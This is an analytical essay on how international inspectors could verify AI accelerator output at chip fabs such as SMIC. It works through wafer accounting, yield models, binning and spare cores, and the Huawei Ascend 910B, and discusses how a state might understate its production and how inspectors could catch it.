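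Companies with plants of different ages usually report wafers in 8-inch equivalents. SMIC multiplies its 12-inch wafers by 2.25, the ratio of the two areas. Accelerators are made on 12-inch wafers, so an inspector who forgot to convert back would overstate the number of wafers by a factor of 2.25. A single production line is also hard to detect in a company-wide total. A line that started 5,000 12-inch wafers a month would account for 11,250 8-inch equivalents, or about 1% of SMIC's monthly capacity of 1.1168 million in the third quarter of 2026. SMIC's utilisation rose by 3.6 percentage points in that quarter, equivalent to roughly 18,000 12-inch wafers a month, or more than three such lines.

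Commercial databases offer outside estimates of individual fabs' capacity, but they often disagree. According to the OECD, one database may list a fab under a single process generation, often the most advanced it can run, while another lists four generations for the same fab. Analysts who rely on the first will tend to overestimate advanced capacity. The OECD also thinks Chinese capacity is probably higher than its data suggest, since some databases added Chinese fabs only after the press had reported on them. It considers confidence intervals meaningless for such figures because they are informed guesses rather than measurements, so inspectors could not use them to calculate anything like sigma-MUF.

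### Wafers still on the line

In a fab running at a steady rate, the number of wafers in process equals the number started each month multiplied by the cycle time, the months a wafer takes to get through. At 5,000 starts a month and a cycle time of three months, 15,000 wafers are in process. *Embracing Chaos* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) describes a very large fab that starts and finishes about 100,000 wafers a month and has 250,000 in process, which implies a cycle time of two and a half months.

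A Prover could use this stock to hide finished wafers. If it claimed that the cycle time had risen from 3 months to 3.2, the formula would predict another 1,000 wafers on the line, so the Prover could remove 1,000 finished ones and the balance would still add up. This would work only once for each claimed increase, and only if nobody counted the wafers on the line.

Cycle times vary for legitimate reasons. Engineers put a lot (a box of up to 25 wafers) on hold when a measurement looks wrong, and it may stay there until someone finds the cause. If 5% of lots wait an extra six months, the average cycle time rises to 3.3 months and the stock to 16,500 wafers. The formula is therefore useful for spotting implausible claims, but it can't replace a count.

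Counting is feasible, because 15,000 wafers fill only about 600 boxes. Inspectors could ask for a list of every box and its location at a given minute, then check some at random while the plant keeps running. If 40 of the boxes were empty or full of dummies, which would hide 1,000 wafers, a sample of 44 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 40, by the same formula that Baker uses for chips. Inspectors would also have to pick boxes from the factory floor and check that they are on the list, since sampling from the list can't find unlisted boxes.

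Engineers split a lot to try different settings on a few wafers each, or send two or three wafers ahead to test a step before they risk the rest. They may merge the parts again later. Each part can have its own lot number, so an inspector who assumes 25 wafers per number will count too many. Inspectors can avoid this error by counting whole wafers by the code on each one. A broken wafer may not have a readable code, but inspectors can still weigh it. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams, so the 1,200 falsely scrapped wafers in the earlier example would leave the scrap bins about 150 kilograms short. The Prover could make up the weight with old test wafers, which are also silicon, so inspectors would need to look at the fragments as well as weigh them.

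Finished wafers can also wait a long time. SMIC attributes the growth of its stock in 2025 to "pre-build", or production ahead of sales, and its closing stock equaled about two months of sales. These wafers are easy to count, but like a die bank, they make a fab's yield look lower than it is. A Prover could also blame a low declared yield on stock that doesn't exist.

### The fab's own records

Modern fabs use a manufacturing execution system (MES), software that gives each lot a number and a route, the full list of steps for its product. When a lot is due for a step, the MES chooses a machine, checks that it is qualified for that product, sends the lot there and selects the settings. It also logs which wafers went through which machine and when, along with any measurements. The entries for one lot, from first step to last, make up its lot history.

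The machines keep logs of their own, such as temperatures, pressures and alarms. A fab with a thousand machines can generate about a petabyte of such readings a year. No inspector could read it all, but it would be possible to check samples against the lot histories and against records that other companies hold:

| Record | Who holds it | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lot histories | Fab | Lots that started but neither finished nor became scrap |
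| Machine logs | Fab | Wafers that belong to no declared lot |
| Blank sales | Silicon supplier | Starts missing from the books |
| Reclaim records | Reclaim company | Test wafers or scrap that never existed |
| Wafer deliveries | Customer or test house | Finished wafers the fab did not declare |

Lithography logs would be especially useful because they record every layer. Patel and Ahmad estimate that a modern 5-nanometre design at TSMC uses about 81 masks, so 5,000 wafers a month would need about 405,000 exposures. To hide another 500 wafers, staff would have to remove or explain 40,500 exposures a month, plus the matching entries from the machines that etch and clean the wafers. Engineers sometimes strip a faulty layer and expose it again, but that would not plausibly account for 10% more exposures.

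However, the Prover controls most of these records and can rewrite them with software. A state could order a fab to filter certain lots out of every database at once, and the inspectors would receive files that agreed with one another. This would be harder if the fab sent the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, which would not reveal their contents but would no longer match if someone edited them later. The Prover would then have to falsify entries as they arose, before it knew which lots the inspectors would ask about. Short-notice inspections at nuclear fuel plants put operators under similar pressure. A Prover that planned ahead could still keep false logs from the first day.

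For that reason, inspectors would want at least one record of their own. Baker proposes that operators account for AI chips and chip-making machines, but he does not list wafers. An instrument that counts the wafers passing through each lithography machine would be a natural addition to the instruments he proposes.

Sales of blank wafers are the other independent source. SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Market Monitor* (2022) covers quarterly shipments by wafer size and the largest suppliers' revenue shares. These figures indicate the size of the market, but inspectors would need the suppliers' invoices to see what one fab had bought. SMIC's invoices may be spread across many suppliers, since its five largest raw-material suppliers provided only 25.7% of its purchases in 2025. Some makers of 12-inch blanks are Chinese, and their invoices would be weaker evidence than those of a Japanese or German supplier.

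### Which product is on the wafer

Wasil and colleagues want fab inspections to determine both the quantity and the nature of the chips. Even a perfect wafer balance covers only the quantity, and a single fab runs dozens or hundreds of designs a year, according to Patel and Ahmad.

Suppose the hypothetical fab declares that it starts 3,000 wafers of phone processors and 2,000 of accelerators each month, but it actually starts 2,000 and 3,000. The total counts of blanks, starts, scrap and shipments are all correct, so the balance still closes to zero. Over a year, the fab starts 12,000 more accelerator wafers than it declared, enough for about 154,000 extra accelerators. This puts its accelerator output 50% above the declared total, and the gain is 12 times what it would get from hiding five points of die yield on 10,000 wafers.

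This is a problem for SMIC, which South China Morning Post described in late 2024 as the only fab operator in mainland China able to make 7-nanometre chips. Huawei has used SMIC's processes of that class for both its phone processors and its Ascend dies, so the two could plausibly share machines, but SMIC's published figures can't be used to tell whether they do. The company divides its wafer revenue among smartphones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected devices, and industrial and automotive products, with no separate category for AI accelerators. Smartphones fell from 23.1% of wafer revenue in 2025 to 14.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which might suggest a shift towards accelerators, or just weak demand for phone chips made on older processes. SMIC does reallocate capacity. In Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*,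 its co-chief executive Zhao Haijun says it did so because demand from Chinese customers grew faster than the rest.

Revenue would not help much to distinguish phone wafers from accelerator wafers. Foundries usually charge by the wafer, and the price depends largely on the process, so the two may cost about the same if they come from the same line.

The missing phone processors are a better clue. If a phone wafer has 500 die sites and 70% of them work, the 12,000 phone wafers that the fab declared but never made should have produced about four million processors. Inspectors could compare that number with the number of phones sold. To explain the gap, the Prover would have to claim a very large die bank or a very low yield, and the inspectors could ask to see the stock or the rejects.

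Inspectors could also look at the wafers on the line. The first patterned layers show the grid of dies, and accelerator dies are usually much larger than phone dies. In this example, a fifth of the boxes on the line would contain the wrong product, so a random sample of 14 boxes would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Because the cycle time is long, every lot will be on the line during at least one visit if inspectors come at irregular intervals of less than three months.

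A foundry's other customers may object to strangers examining their designs, but inspectors need only the spacing of the dies, which reveals very little about the circuits. A more serious difficulty is that designers could avoid large dies by splitting an accelerator into several dies, each the size of a phone processor, and joining them in the package, with some loss of performance. Inspectors would then need to identify the circuit itself.

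## Dies per wafer and the mathematics of yield

Once inspectors know how many accelerator wafers a fab has finished, they still need the number of die sites on each wafer and the die yield. They can check the number of sites with little help from the Prover. Engineers have several competing formulas for the yield.

### Fitting dies on a round wafer

For a wafer of diameter d and dies of area A, a common estimate of the number of die sites is

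**N = π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)**

The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge, which occur because rectangles do not fill a circle. A square die has a diagonal of √(2A), so the wafer's edge, which is πd long, cuts through roughly πd ÷ √(2A) dies. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) uses this formula to predict how many working chips a given budget will buy.

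For a 300-millimetre wafer and a die of 665 square millimetres, the estimate is 106.3 − 25.8, or about 80 sites. A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure (Watson, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*). A die that fills this area measures 858 square millimetres, which gives an estimate of 82.4 − 22.8, or about 60 sites. The hypothetical fab with 60 sites per wafer would therefore be making dies of about the maximum size.

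The formula leaves out the scribe lines, the narrow strips between dies where the saw cuts. It also leaves out the edge exclusion, a ring at the rim where the films and patterns are too uneven to use. With scribe lines 0.1 millimetres wide and a 3-millimetre edge exclusion, the estimate for the 665-square-millimetre die falls from 80 to 76.

The shape of the die and the position of the grid also affect the count, and can raise it above the formula's estimate. A well-centred grid fits 64 complete dies of 26 by 33 millimetres on the wafer with the 3-millimetre ring left empty, in eight rows of 4, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 8 and 4. An inspector who relied on the formula would expect 60, four too few per wafer.

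The formula is useful for a rough check from a distance, but an inspector inside the fab should just count the dies. A photograph of one wafer is enough, because the masks fix the grid, which is the same on every wafer of a given product.

Inspectors can easily verify the die size even if the Prover refuses to show a wafer. They can take an accelerator from a data centre or buy one, open the package and measure the die. An error of 0.1 millimetres on each side of a 665-square-millimetre die changes the area by less than 1%. If the Prover had declared 800 square millimetres, which implies about 65 sites, the first measurement would reveal about 15 undeclared sites per wafer. The Prover can't change the die size without a new design and new masks, so the measurement stays valid for the life of the product. Inspectors should still open several accelerators, in case the Prover makes the die in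 two sizes.

### The Poisson model

Suppose that particles and other flaws land on a wafer randomly and independently, and that each one ruins the die it lands on. The defect density, D0, is the average number of these defects per square centimetre. A die of area A, now in square centimetres, has λ = D0 × A defects on average. Some dies get two or three defects and others get none, and only those with none work.

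To find their share, divide the die into n squares so small that none is likely to contain more than one defect. Each square has a defect with probability λ/n. The die works only if all n squares are clear, which happens with probability (1 − λ/n)ⁿ. As the squares shrink and n grows, this approaches

**Y = e^(−λ) = e^(−D0 × A)**

A 665-square-millimetre die has an area of 6.65 square centimetres. At a D0 of 0.1, it has 0.665 defects on average and the yield is 51%. At 0.2, it has 1.33 defects on average and the yield is 26%, because doubling the defect density squares the yield.

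### When defects cluster

Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch might put 20 defects on three dies and ruin only those three, when the same defects, if scattered, would ruin a dozen or more. The Poisson model therefore usually predicts too low a yield for large dies.

The standard correction treats the defect density as something that varies from place to place, and averages the Poisson yield over that variation. In Murphy's model the density follows a triangular distribution, which rises from zero to a peak at D0 and falls back to zero at twice D0. The average works out as

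**Y = ((1 − e^(−λ)) ÷ λ)²**

The negative binomial model uses a more flexible distribution, the gamma, whose spread depends on a clustering parameter, α:

**Y = (1 + λ/α)^(−α)**

A small α means strong clustering. As α grows, the density becomes more uniform and the formula turns back into the Poisson model. For a die of 6.65 square centimetres, the three models give:

| Defects per cm² | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, α = 2 |
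|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 53% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 31% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 7% | 12% | 18% |

The models make similar predictions when yield is high, but they diverge as yield falls. At a defect density of 0.4, the negative binomial model predicts more than twice as many working dies as the Poisson model.

Specialists have not settled on one yield model. Watson and colleagues use Murphy's. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) uses the negative binomial on the grounds that the Poisson model misses defect clustering. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) also uses the negative binomial, and puts the average number of defects on a die near the exposure limit at about 1.05 when D0 is 0.15. At that average, only 35% of dies would be flawless under the Poisson model and 43% under the negative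 binomial with an α of 2. The paper calls it impractical to require every chip to be defect-free, and designers do sell many salvaged dies.

Even a Verifier who chose the right model would need the right α. The ranges Du and colleagues list for three older processes together run from 1 to 8. If D0 were known to be exactly 0.2, a 6.65-square-centimetre die would yield 43% with an α of 1 and 29% with an α of 8. A Prover with a true yield of 36% could declare 26% and defend the figure with a textbook formula.

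### Losses that the density does not capture

Strictly, the area in these formulas is the critical area, the part of the die where a defect would be fatal. A small particle does no harm where the wires are wide and far apart. Watson and colleagues treat a processor die as entirely critical but count only 15% of the interposer, the silicon slab connecting the dies inside the package. One interposer in their study has an area about seven times the exposure limit, and Murphy's model still gives it a yield of 43.5% at a defect density of 0.1. If all of it were critical, the yield would be under 3%.

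Spare parts also shrink the critical area. *YAP+* (2025), a yield model for bonding chips together, counts only the region where a single defect would disable every copy of a duplicated connection. Accelerators contain a lot of duplication, so treating the whole die as critical probably underestimates yield. If 80% of the 6.65-square-centimetre die were critical, Murphy's yield at 0.1 defects per square centimetre would rise from 53% to 60%. An inspector would need the chip's layout, which the designer has, to calculate the true fraction.

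Other losses have little to do with stray particles. Systematic losses come from a fault that repeats, such as a process step that works badly near the rim of every wafer. Parametric losses are dies with no defect at all that run too slowly or draw too much power. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* lists both, along with differences between wafers and dies that fail burn-in, a stress test at high temperature and voltage. Engineers often account for such losses with a separate factor:

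**Y = Y(systematic and parametric) × Y(random defects)**

If 10% of dies fail for reasons other than random defects, the 53% yield from Murphy's model falls to 48%. This 10% loss may not change much with die area, which makes it harder to infer one product's yield from another's.

### Learning curves

A new process starts with a low yield, which improves as engineers trace each type of defect to its cause. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes a slide on which TSMC plotted defect density against time for four process generations. All four curves fall steeply around the start of mass production, some faster than others, but the chart has no numbers on its density axis. TSMC attributed the speed of improvement to production volume and the variety of products on the line, since problems show up sooner with more wafers and more designs.

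Initial yields can differ widely between companies. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, relay reports that Samsung's first 3-nanometre process yielded 10–20% after mass production began in 2022, while TSMC's yielded 60–80% a few months later. They also point out that such figures usually refer to a standard test chip, so a quoted yield is of little use to an inspector who doesn't know the area of the die it refers to.

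Defect densities are easier to apply across products than yields are, and companies sometimes publish them to attract customers. Cutress (2020), in *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*, reports two for TSMC. For Intel's 18A process, Tom's Hardware's *Intel says defect density at 18A is 'healthy'* (2024) quotes then chief executive Pat Gelsinger, and TechSpot reports a later estimate by the analyst firm BlueFin. Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch* gives an unconfirmed figure for Intel's next process, which isn't yet in production. The last column applies the Poisson model to a 665-square-millimetre die.

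| Process | Date of figure | Defects per cm² | Yield at 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 7 nm (N7) | November 2019 | 0.09 | 55% |
| TSMC 5 nm (N5) | August 2020 | 0.10–0.11 | 48–51% |
| Intel 18A | 2024 | below 0.4 | above 7% |
| Intel 18A | July 2026 | near 0.1 (analyst's estimate) | about 51% |
| Intel 14A | June 2026 | 0.5 (unconfirmed) | 4% |

TSMC's 7-nanometre figure dates from three quarters after mass production began. The company expected its 5-nanometre defect density to fall below 0.10 within a quarter, and by June 2021 it was saying that its 5-nanometre process yielded better than its 7-nanometre one (Frumusanu, 2021, *TSMC Manufacturing Update*). TechSpot gives a range of 0.1 to 0.2 for mature processes in general.

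These defect densities are company claims or guesses about companies. A chipmaker wants its defect density to look low to customers, but a Prover would want it to look high to inspectors. An old investor presentation could therefore be useful evidence against a later declaration.

Comparing densities between companies is riskier. TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026) includes the warning that Intel may not count defects the same way it did 16 years ago. Cutress suggests that TSMC's 5-nanometre process yields better partly because one EUV step replaces four older lithography steps, each of which is a chance to lose dies. SMIC has to keep the older steps. But TSMC's original 7-nanometre process reached 0.09 without EUV, so the lack of EUV does not prove that a high declared density is true.

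While yields are still improving, the Prover could also lie more subtly by always declaring the yield it had reached three months earlier. Its declared curve would have exactly the right shape. TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) reports that Intel's chief executive said in May 2026 that 18A yields were improving by 7% to 8% a month. It isn't clear whether he meant percentage points or relative growth. If he meant relative growth, yield would rise by about 24% in three months, and a Prover at that rate would understate its output by about a fifth for as long as the rate lasted.

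### Why large dies magnify small changes

Under the Poisson model, raising D0 by 0.01 cuts the yield of a 6.65-square-centimetre die by about 6.4% of its value, compared with about 1% for a one-square-centimetre phone processor. The model's exponent is proportional to die area, so the larger die is about 6.65 times as sensitive to D0. Similarly, Shilov, a journalist who covers the industry, writes that Intel's D0 of 0.4 is good enough for usable yields on phone-sized chips but a serious problem for large AI dies.

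This makes a published defect density less informative for accelerators than it looks. Even TSMC's narrow range for its 5-nanometre process, 0.10 to 0.11, corresponds to a difference of three percentage points in accelerator yield. If the Verifier knew only that the process was mature, the density could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, and the yield anywhere from 26% to 51% before allowing for clustering.

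### Luck averages out

Whether a given die works is partly a matter of chance, but over a year's production a Prover could credibly blame only a very small shortfall on bad luck.

Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 accelerator wafers with 80 die sites each and a true yield of 50%. Of the 800,000 dies, 400,000 are expected to work. If each die works or fails independently, the standard deviation of the number of working dies is √(800,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 450, which is 0.1% of the expected number.

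Assuming that dies fail independently is too optimistic, because dies on the same wafer are processed together. Suppose instead that yield varies between wafers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Over 10,000 wafers, the standard error of the average is still only 0.1 points, or 800 dies. If whole lots of 25 wafers vary together, there are only 400 independent draws, and the standard error grows to 0.5 points, or 4,000 dies, which is 1% of the output.

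A systematic error, like that of the badly calibrated scale in a plutonium plant, does not shrink this way. If the Verifier thinks D0 is 0.11 when it is 0.10, its Poisson estimate will be about 26,000 dies too low. If it has the right D0 but uses the Poisson model for a line whose defects cluster with an α of 2, its estimate will be about 39,000 dies too low.

This distinction matters in Du and colleagues' simulations. They draw one defect density and one α at random for each production run and apply them to every wafer in it, so the spread in the number of good chips grows in proportion to the number of wafers. They attribute the spread to variation between wafers, but that would mostly cancel out over many wafers. Their set-up better describes an inspector's position, because the fab has a particular defect density that the inspector doesn't know. If their range for a 45-nanometre process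 applied to a 665-square-millimetre die, the yield would be between 39% and 61%.

### Estimating yield without the Prover's word

A Verifier that distrusts the declared yield can check it against test structures, inspection data, the yield of smaller products on the same line, and a sample of finished wafers.

Test structures are simple circuits that a fab prints to monitor its process, often in the scribe lines. Arrays of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, are popular because their repeating cells make faults easy to find. An inspector could read test structures electrically without learning much about the customer's chip. But with a one-square-millimetre circuit beside each of 80 die sites and a D0 of 0.1, a wafer would show only 0.08 defects on average. The Verifier would have to read about 1,250 wafers to find the roughly 100 defects it needs to estimate the density to within 10%,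 and that error would still leave the accelerator yield uncertain by more than three percentage points.

Extrapolating yield from a small chip to a large die adds a worse error. In 2019 TSMC announced an average yield of 80% for a 5-nanometre test chip. From this, AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* derived a density of 1.271 defects per square centimetre and a yield of 32% for a die of 100 square millimetres. These figures fit Murphy's model and a test chip of about 18 square millimetres. For a die of 665 square millimetres, the same test-chip result implies a yield of 1.4% under Murphy's model, 0.03% under the Poisson model and 3.5% under the negative binomial model with an α of 2. The process was immature, and the models' estimates get closer as defect density falls, but the Verifier can't determine from the test chip alone which model to use.

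Simple structures can also work when real circuits do not. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, announced in July 2025 that its 2-nanometre transistors behaved as expected. A year later it had reportedly still not shown working SRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*.

Inspection machines scan wafers between process steps and count the visible flaws. Many of these flaws are harmless, and some fatal ones are invisible, so the fab needs a kill ratio, the share of detected flaws that ruin a die. If the scanners find one flaw per square centimetre and the kill ratio is 10%, D0 is 0.1 and the Poisson yield is 51%. At a kill ratio of 15%, the yield is 37%. Engineers work out the ratio by comparing the scans with wafer test results, so the Verifier would still be relying on the Prover's test data.

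The instruments add their own error. Patel and Ahmad say that measurement uncertainty sometimes exceeds 25% of the total variation that a process can tolerate. Two machines of the same type may differ so much that a fab uses each one only for certain layers. Scans are still good at showing change. If the Prover declares that yield fell by ten points in March, but the scanners recorded nothing unusual during the preceding months, the Prover needs to explain the discrepancy.

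Someone outside the Prover's control, such as a foreign customer, may know the yield of a smaller product made on the same line. TSMC does not publish its yields, but Xataka's *Apple encuentra en los 2 nm una salida a sus problemas* reports leaks that put its 2-nanometre process near 60% in March 2025 and near 90% more recently. Suppose a phone processor of one square centimetre yields 90%. Under the Poisson model, an accelerator die with 6.65 times the area yields 0.9 to the power of 6.65, or 50%. Murphy's model gives 51%, and the negative binomial, again with an α of 2, gives 54%. The models agree fairly well here because the phone chip is large enough to keep the extrapolation to the accelerator fairly short.

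The weak point is the assumption that random defects cause all of the phone chip's losses. Suppose half of them are parametric, so that 5% of dies fail at any size and random defects kill about another 5%. The accelerator would then yield 67%, not 50%, from the same 90% phone-chip yield. To separate the two kinds of loss, the Verifier would want to see how yield falls with area, using at least two products of different sizes and preferably several. SMIC makes many products, but its foreign customers may not use the lines that make 7-nanometre chips, and for Huawei's own phone processors the Verifier would have to rely on yields reported by Huawei.

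Inspectors can measure yield without a model by picking finished wafers at random before wafer test, keeping them in custody, and watching the test or running it themselves. For a single wafer with 80 dies and a yield of 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of 5.6 points, and differences between wafers might add another 10. A random sample of 50 wafers narrows the estimate to about ±3 points with 95% confidence, and 500 wafers to about ±1 point. Testing does not destroy the wafers, so the fab would lose only time.

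The sample has to cover the whole year, because if the process was still improving, a yield measured in December would be too high for wafers finished in the spring. Inspectors would also have to choose the wafers after the last process step, because a Prover that knew earlier which wafers they would take could run those wafers through a badly adjusted machine.

The test programme normally comes from the designer, so an inspector who runs the test will still be applying the designer's pass criteria to each die. A programme with an unusually strict limit on speed or power would fail dies that work. Inspectors could compare its limits with the speeds and power draw of accelerators already in use, and ask why a die should fail at a speed that the shipped product never reaches. The designer might have a good answer, because chips slow down with age and manufacturers normally leave some margin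 at test. The inspectors would then have to judge how much margin is reasonable.

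## Binning, partly working dies and packaging losses

The test programme contains the pass limits, so two inspectors could test the same wafer on the same machine using programmes with different limits and correctly report different yields. The die yield in the basic formula therefore depends on the limits the designer chooses as well as on the condition of the silicon.

### What the test programme decides

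A wafer tester measures quantities such as a die's highest speed with correct results, its leakage (current that flows through transistors that should be off) and its number of working cores, and the test programme compares each measurement with a limit. A die that leaks slightly more than the limit still works, but it draws more power and runs hotter, which may matter a lot to a commercial customer and very little to a government with cheap electricity.

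In a sample programme from IEEE, the engineering society, each test outcome has a code, a "good" or "bad" label, a colour for the wafer map, and a setting for whether to test the die again. Changing a label from "bad" to "good" would turn all the rejects with that outcome into products. Any die that matches no listed outcome goes into a default bin, which the programmer has marked "bad".

Manufacturers also change pass limits for legitimate reasons. In adaptive testing, as the IEEE Electronics Packaging Society describes it, a manufacturer may change the test voltage, the clock frequency, the tests themselves, the pass limits and the grading of dies during production. An inspector who approves a test programme in January can't assume the fab is still using it in June, and would want a dated copy of every version.

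Manufacturers also discard some dies that pass their electrical tests. Semiconductor Engineering's *How Guardbanding Of Inline Wafer Defects Can Improve Chip Reliability Insurance* describes how they remove suspect dies from the wafer map, along with extra dies around a known defect, because a partly damaged chip can pass and then fail in use. Carmakers and medical companies have good reasons to want this, but a Prover could cite the same reasons for rejecting dies that would run for years in a data centre.

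Some working dies fail testing by mistake, for example because the test needles make poor contact. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology's Growing Role In Reducing False Defects* says that even a quarter of a percent becomes very expensive over millions of units. At that rate, a fab that makes 400,000 working dies a year would wrongly reject 1,000 of them.

The equipment also limits the number of speed grades. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Testing More To Boost Profits*, the machine that handles the parts typically has four or five output trays, one of them for bad parts, which leaves three or four for speed grades. A chip that falls between two grades is assigned to the slower one, and a chip below the slowest grade goes into the bad tray even if it works.

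### Spare cores

An AI accelerator does most of its arithmetic in many copies of the same core, so a designer can include more copies than the product needs and switch off the ones that fail. The die in Nvidia's H100 has 144 of these cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Nvidia lists 132 active cores in the SXM5 version, which sits on a server board, and 114 in the version that plugs into a standard PCIe slot. At launch, it gave their peak speeds as 1,000 and 800 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) in the 16-bit format common in AI training.

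Nvidia does not explain why the other units are disabled. Spheron, which sells computing services, writes that dies unable to run 132 units reliably can still ship with 114. A vendor's blog is weak evidence of Nvidia's practice, but the explanation is consistent with the unit counts.

A binomial model shows how much a few spares help. Suppose a die has n cores, and each fails independently with probability f. The chance that at least k of them work is

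**P = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × (1 − f)^i × f^(n − i)**

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cores out of n. Take a die with 25 cores and a 4% failure rate per core. All 25 work with probability 0.96²⁵, or 36%. Exactly one fails with probability 25 × 0.04 × 0.96²⁴, or 37.5%, so a designer who tolerates one bad core roughly doubles the yield. For a wafer with 80 die sites, and ignoring every part of the die except its cores:

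| Cores required | Share of dies that pass | Good dies per wafer | Active cores per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36% | 29 | 721 |
| 24 | 74% | 59 | 1,413 |
| 23 | 92% | 74 | 1,699 |
| 22 | 98% | 79 | 1,731 |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 80 | 1,599 |

The last column assumes that every die runs only the required number of cores, even if more of them work.

Applying the same model to the H100 requires knowing how the units are grouped. Nvidia builds them in pairs, and the SXM5 version has 66 of the 72 pairs active. If Nvidia could switch off units one at a time, and each failed 4% of the time, 99.5% of dies would have at least 132 working units. If a fault in one unit also takes out its partner, only 67% of dies would have 66 working pairs. In that case, an inspector who knew the failure rate but assumed that units could be switched off individually would wrongly count about a third of all dies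 as usable.

### The Ascend 910B grades

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used technical documents to identify at least four grades of Huawei's Ascend 910B, with between 20 and 25 active cores. Huawei seems to have first specified 25 cores for the top grade, the 910B1, and then reduced the number to 24. In the model above, that change would raise the share of qualifying dies from 36% to 74% without any improvement in SMIC's manufacturing.

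The lower grades also depend on clock speed. By CSET's formula, the 910B3's 313 TFLOPS and 1.8 gigahertz imply 20 active cores. The 910B4 has the same number of cores but runs at about 1.65 gigahertz and reaches 280 TFLOPS. CSET had to correct Huawei's figures to calculate this. Huawei's documents listed the same clock speed and number of cores for both grades but different performance, and they gave conflicting clock speeds for the 910B4. Inspectors who work from published specifications should expect similar errors.

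CSET offered two explanations for the 910B having fewer active cores than the first-generation Ascend 910, which had up to 32. Huawei may have kept the 32-core layout and found that too few cores worked, or it may have designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more dies from each wafer. CSET calculates that removing six cores from the first-generation die would have let 131 dies fit on a wafer instead of 120. But the die photographs in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* match neither explanation. They appear to show 25 cores on a die of about 666 square millimetres, larger than the first generation's 456. If that count is right, the original 910B1 needed all 25 cores to work, and the cut to 24 active cores left one spare.

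The size of the cores limits how much spare cores can help. CSET gives 5.7 square millimetres for each core of the first generation. If the 910B's cores are about the same size, all 25 cover only a fifth of its die. Much of the rest is memory, wiring between the cores and connections to the outside. At a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, the Poisson model gives a 51% chance that the whole die has no defects and a 59% chance that the area outside the cores has none. Switching off bad cores would therefore add at most eight percentage points to the yield. Designers usually put spare rows into on-chip memory as well, so the total gain from spares is probably larger, but an outsider can't tell by how much.

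Partly working dies make a reported yield hard to interpret. SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, quotes a passage from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (Allen, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies. In it, a source says that about 16 of the roughly 80 Huawei 910B dies on a wafer are fully functional, and that unknown shares of the rest work with degraded performance or are dead. Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, doubted a similar report of a 20% yield, partly because production would be uneconomic at that level and the reporter might have misunderstood what the figure counted.

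Suppose the 20% is the share of dies with no defects at all. If only cores failed, the failure rate per core would be 6.2%, and more than 99% of dies would have at least 20 working cores. If instead every defect outside the cores made the die unusable, only 28% of dies would be usable with at least 20 working cores. A wafer with 16 perfect dies could therefore yield anywhere from 23 to 80 dies that could do the work of a 910B3.

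CSIS found little demand for degraded chips among Huawei's customers, although Nvidia's customers do buy them. Commercial demand is a poor guide to what a secret programme would accept, because a programme with no legal supply can't hold out for better chips. Mixing slow and fast chips in one training run wastes some capacity because the fast chips often have to wait for the slowest, but a Prover could avoid this by grouping its rejects by speed.

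### Counting chips or computing power

An agreement could limit total computing power instead of the number of chips. One advantage is that it is harder to lower a count of cores than a count of good dies by changing definitions. In the 25-core example, a wafer has 80 × 25 × 0.96, or 1,920, working cores however the designer sorts the dies. Lowering the requirement from 22 cores to 20 would slightly increase the number of chips but reduce the number of active cores by 8%.

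Counting chips and measuring computing power can give very different pictures of a country's output. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same theoretical processing power, the totals are 880,000 and 23 million. On these estimates, Huawei's output is about a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips and less than 4% by computing power. Chips made by the same company can also differ widely in processing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, as a degraded H200, and puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's.

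Manufacturers choose how to calculate a chip's computing power. Huawei advertised 320 TFLOPS for the first Ascend 910 and 400 for the best 910B. CSET found that for the first generation Huawei had counted only the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic, while for the second it also counted the vector units. Counting both types of unit would have given the first chip 340 TFLOPS, so a quarter of the apparent improvement came from the change of method. An agreement would need to fix the method and the number format in advance.

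The theoretical figure also leaves out memory, software and the links between chips. Epoch thinks Huawei's chips probably trail Nvidia's by more in practice than in theory, because Huawei's software is less mature. This bias is fairly harmless for arms control because it overstates what a chip can do. A false declaration of active cores or clock speed is more dangerous. Inspectors can check the grade of an accelerator from a data centre by running it, but they can't learn anything about rejected dies this way.

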